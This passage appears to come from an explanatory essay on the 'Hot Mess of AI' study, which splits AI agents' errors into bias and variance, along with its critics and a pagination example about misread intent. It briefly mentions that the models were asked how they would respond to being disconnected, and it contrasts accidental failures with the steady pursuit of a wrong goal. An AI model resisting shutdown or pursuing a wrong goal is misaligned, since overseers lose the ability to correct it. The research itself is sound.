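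For SWE-bench Verified, they ran each model 30 times on every task and recorded which of the project's tests passed. Let y be 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and p the share of runs in which a given test passes. The error on that test is the average of (1 − y)², which equals 1 − p. It splits into a bias² of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, so on a single test it equals p, the pass rate. Across many tests, it is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen failure would become a pass if the agent tried again.

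Error and error-incoherence can rise together. An agent that always passes nine tests and always fails the tenth has an error of 10% and an incoherence of 0, while an agent that passes each of ten tests 70% of the time has an error of 30% and an incoherence of 70%.

For multiple-choice questions the researchers used probabilities over the possible answers. With y as the correct answer, f as the model's probabilities in one run and f̄ as a normalised geometric average over runs, the split is

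E[CE(y, f)] = D(y ‖ f̄) + E[D(f̄ ‖ f)]

CE is cross-entropy, which penalizes giving the right answer a low probability, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term on the right corresponds to bias² and the second to variance. The formula assumes that every question has exactly one correct answer and that the benchmark's labels are right.

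The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, all from 2025. Besides attempting SWE-bench tasks, they answered science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and questions about safety-related attitudes, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. The researchers also trained small models to imitate an algorithm that minimizes a mathematical function step by step.

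The clearest finding is that error-incoherence rose with length across these tasks, whether the researchers grouped questions by how long a model reasoned or by how many actions it took. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so difficulty could explain this. To control for difficulty, the researchers split each question's runs at the median length. The longer runs were still more incoherent, although both groups had similar accuracy.

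The effect of model size varied more. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their incoherence stayed level or rose, though these results were noisy. Among the small imitation models, bias fell faster than variance as size increased. Raising the reasoning budget lowered incoherence slightly for most models, and averaging several answers lowered it considerably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

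### What critics objected to

Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepts that outputs vary more on complex tasks but rejects the policy conclusions. She mainly objects that the method compares outputs with benchmark labels, so it can't detect a model that stays consistent while gradually drifting from the truth. If the labels are right, though, the method does count consistent errors as bias. Her objection is stronger for open-ended work, where there is no label to compare with. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge in their summary that the method needs well-defined targets.

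Other critics objected to the word "incoherence", because a model that hardly ever fails can still get a high incoherence score. If a model's bias almost disappears and a little variance remains, nearly all of its few errors count as incoherent. The researchers later revised their summary to clarify that they meant incoherence in errors. Critics also thought the paper overstated its results on model size, since larger models were often at least as consistent as smaller ones.

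Comparing runs within the same question also has a weakness. A short chain of reasoning may support only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one can make almost any of them seem plausible. Longer runs would then disagree more because of the question, not because the model loses track of the task. Length here is also measured by the reasoning and actions the model produces, so it depends on how the run goes.

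The most important objection to treating bias as evidence of misreading is that inability can also make a model fail consistently. The smallest imitation models failed consistently because they couldn't follow the algorithm, and a model that always gets the same chemistry question wrong probably doesn't know the answer.

### Why neither bias nor variance measures misread intent

A vague request can produce the same wrong reading every time or a different reading each time. Suppose an agent can build either kind of pagination, the developer wants page links, and the agent fails only when it chooses infinite scroll:

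| Runs in which the agent chooses infinite scroll | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Half | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| One in ten | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

Every error in the table is a misreading, but these errors are all bias in the first row and mostly variance in the last. An agent that understood the request but introduced a bug in the same shares of runs would produce the same numbers.

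Real agents seem to misread some tasks the same way in every run and others differently each time. Mehta found that on 19 of 50 tasks, GPT-5 submitted a patch in all five runs and failed every time. The failed patches for a task resembled each other, which Mehta takes as a sign of a repeated misreading. But Mehta mainly compares them with patches for unrelated tasks, and any two attempts at the same bug will tend to edit the same files and use the same names. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found in 1,140 runs that the quality of the task description affected consistency more than the choice of model did, and that runs tended to diverge early. This would fit agents that read an unclear request differently each time.

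*The Hot Mess of AI* shows that errors become more incoherent as runs get longer, meaning that failures recur less reliably. This could happen whether misreadings were becoming more common or rarer, so it isn't evidence that misreading falls with length. On the science questions, bias also grew with longer reasoning, though more slowly than variance. Most of these tasks also leave little room to misread what the person wants.

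Within the length-by-information design, researchers could use repeated runs to calculate bias² and variance separately with full information and with ordinary instructions, then see which grows when details are missing. If the growth is mostly in variance, users could catch many misreadings by running the agent twice and comparing the results. If it is mostly in bias, this check would miss many of them, because the agent would misread the task the same way each time. Agreement between runs is still a good sign on average. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that agents were right on 82–87% of tasks when their runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, compared with 41–65% when there were four or more.
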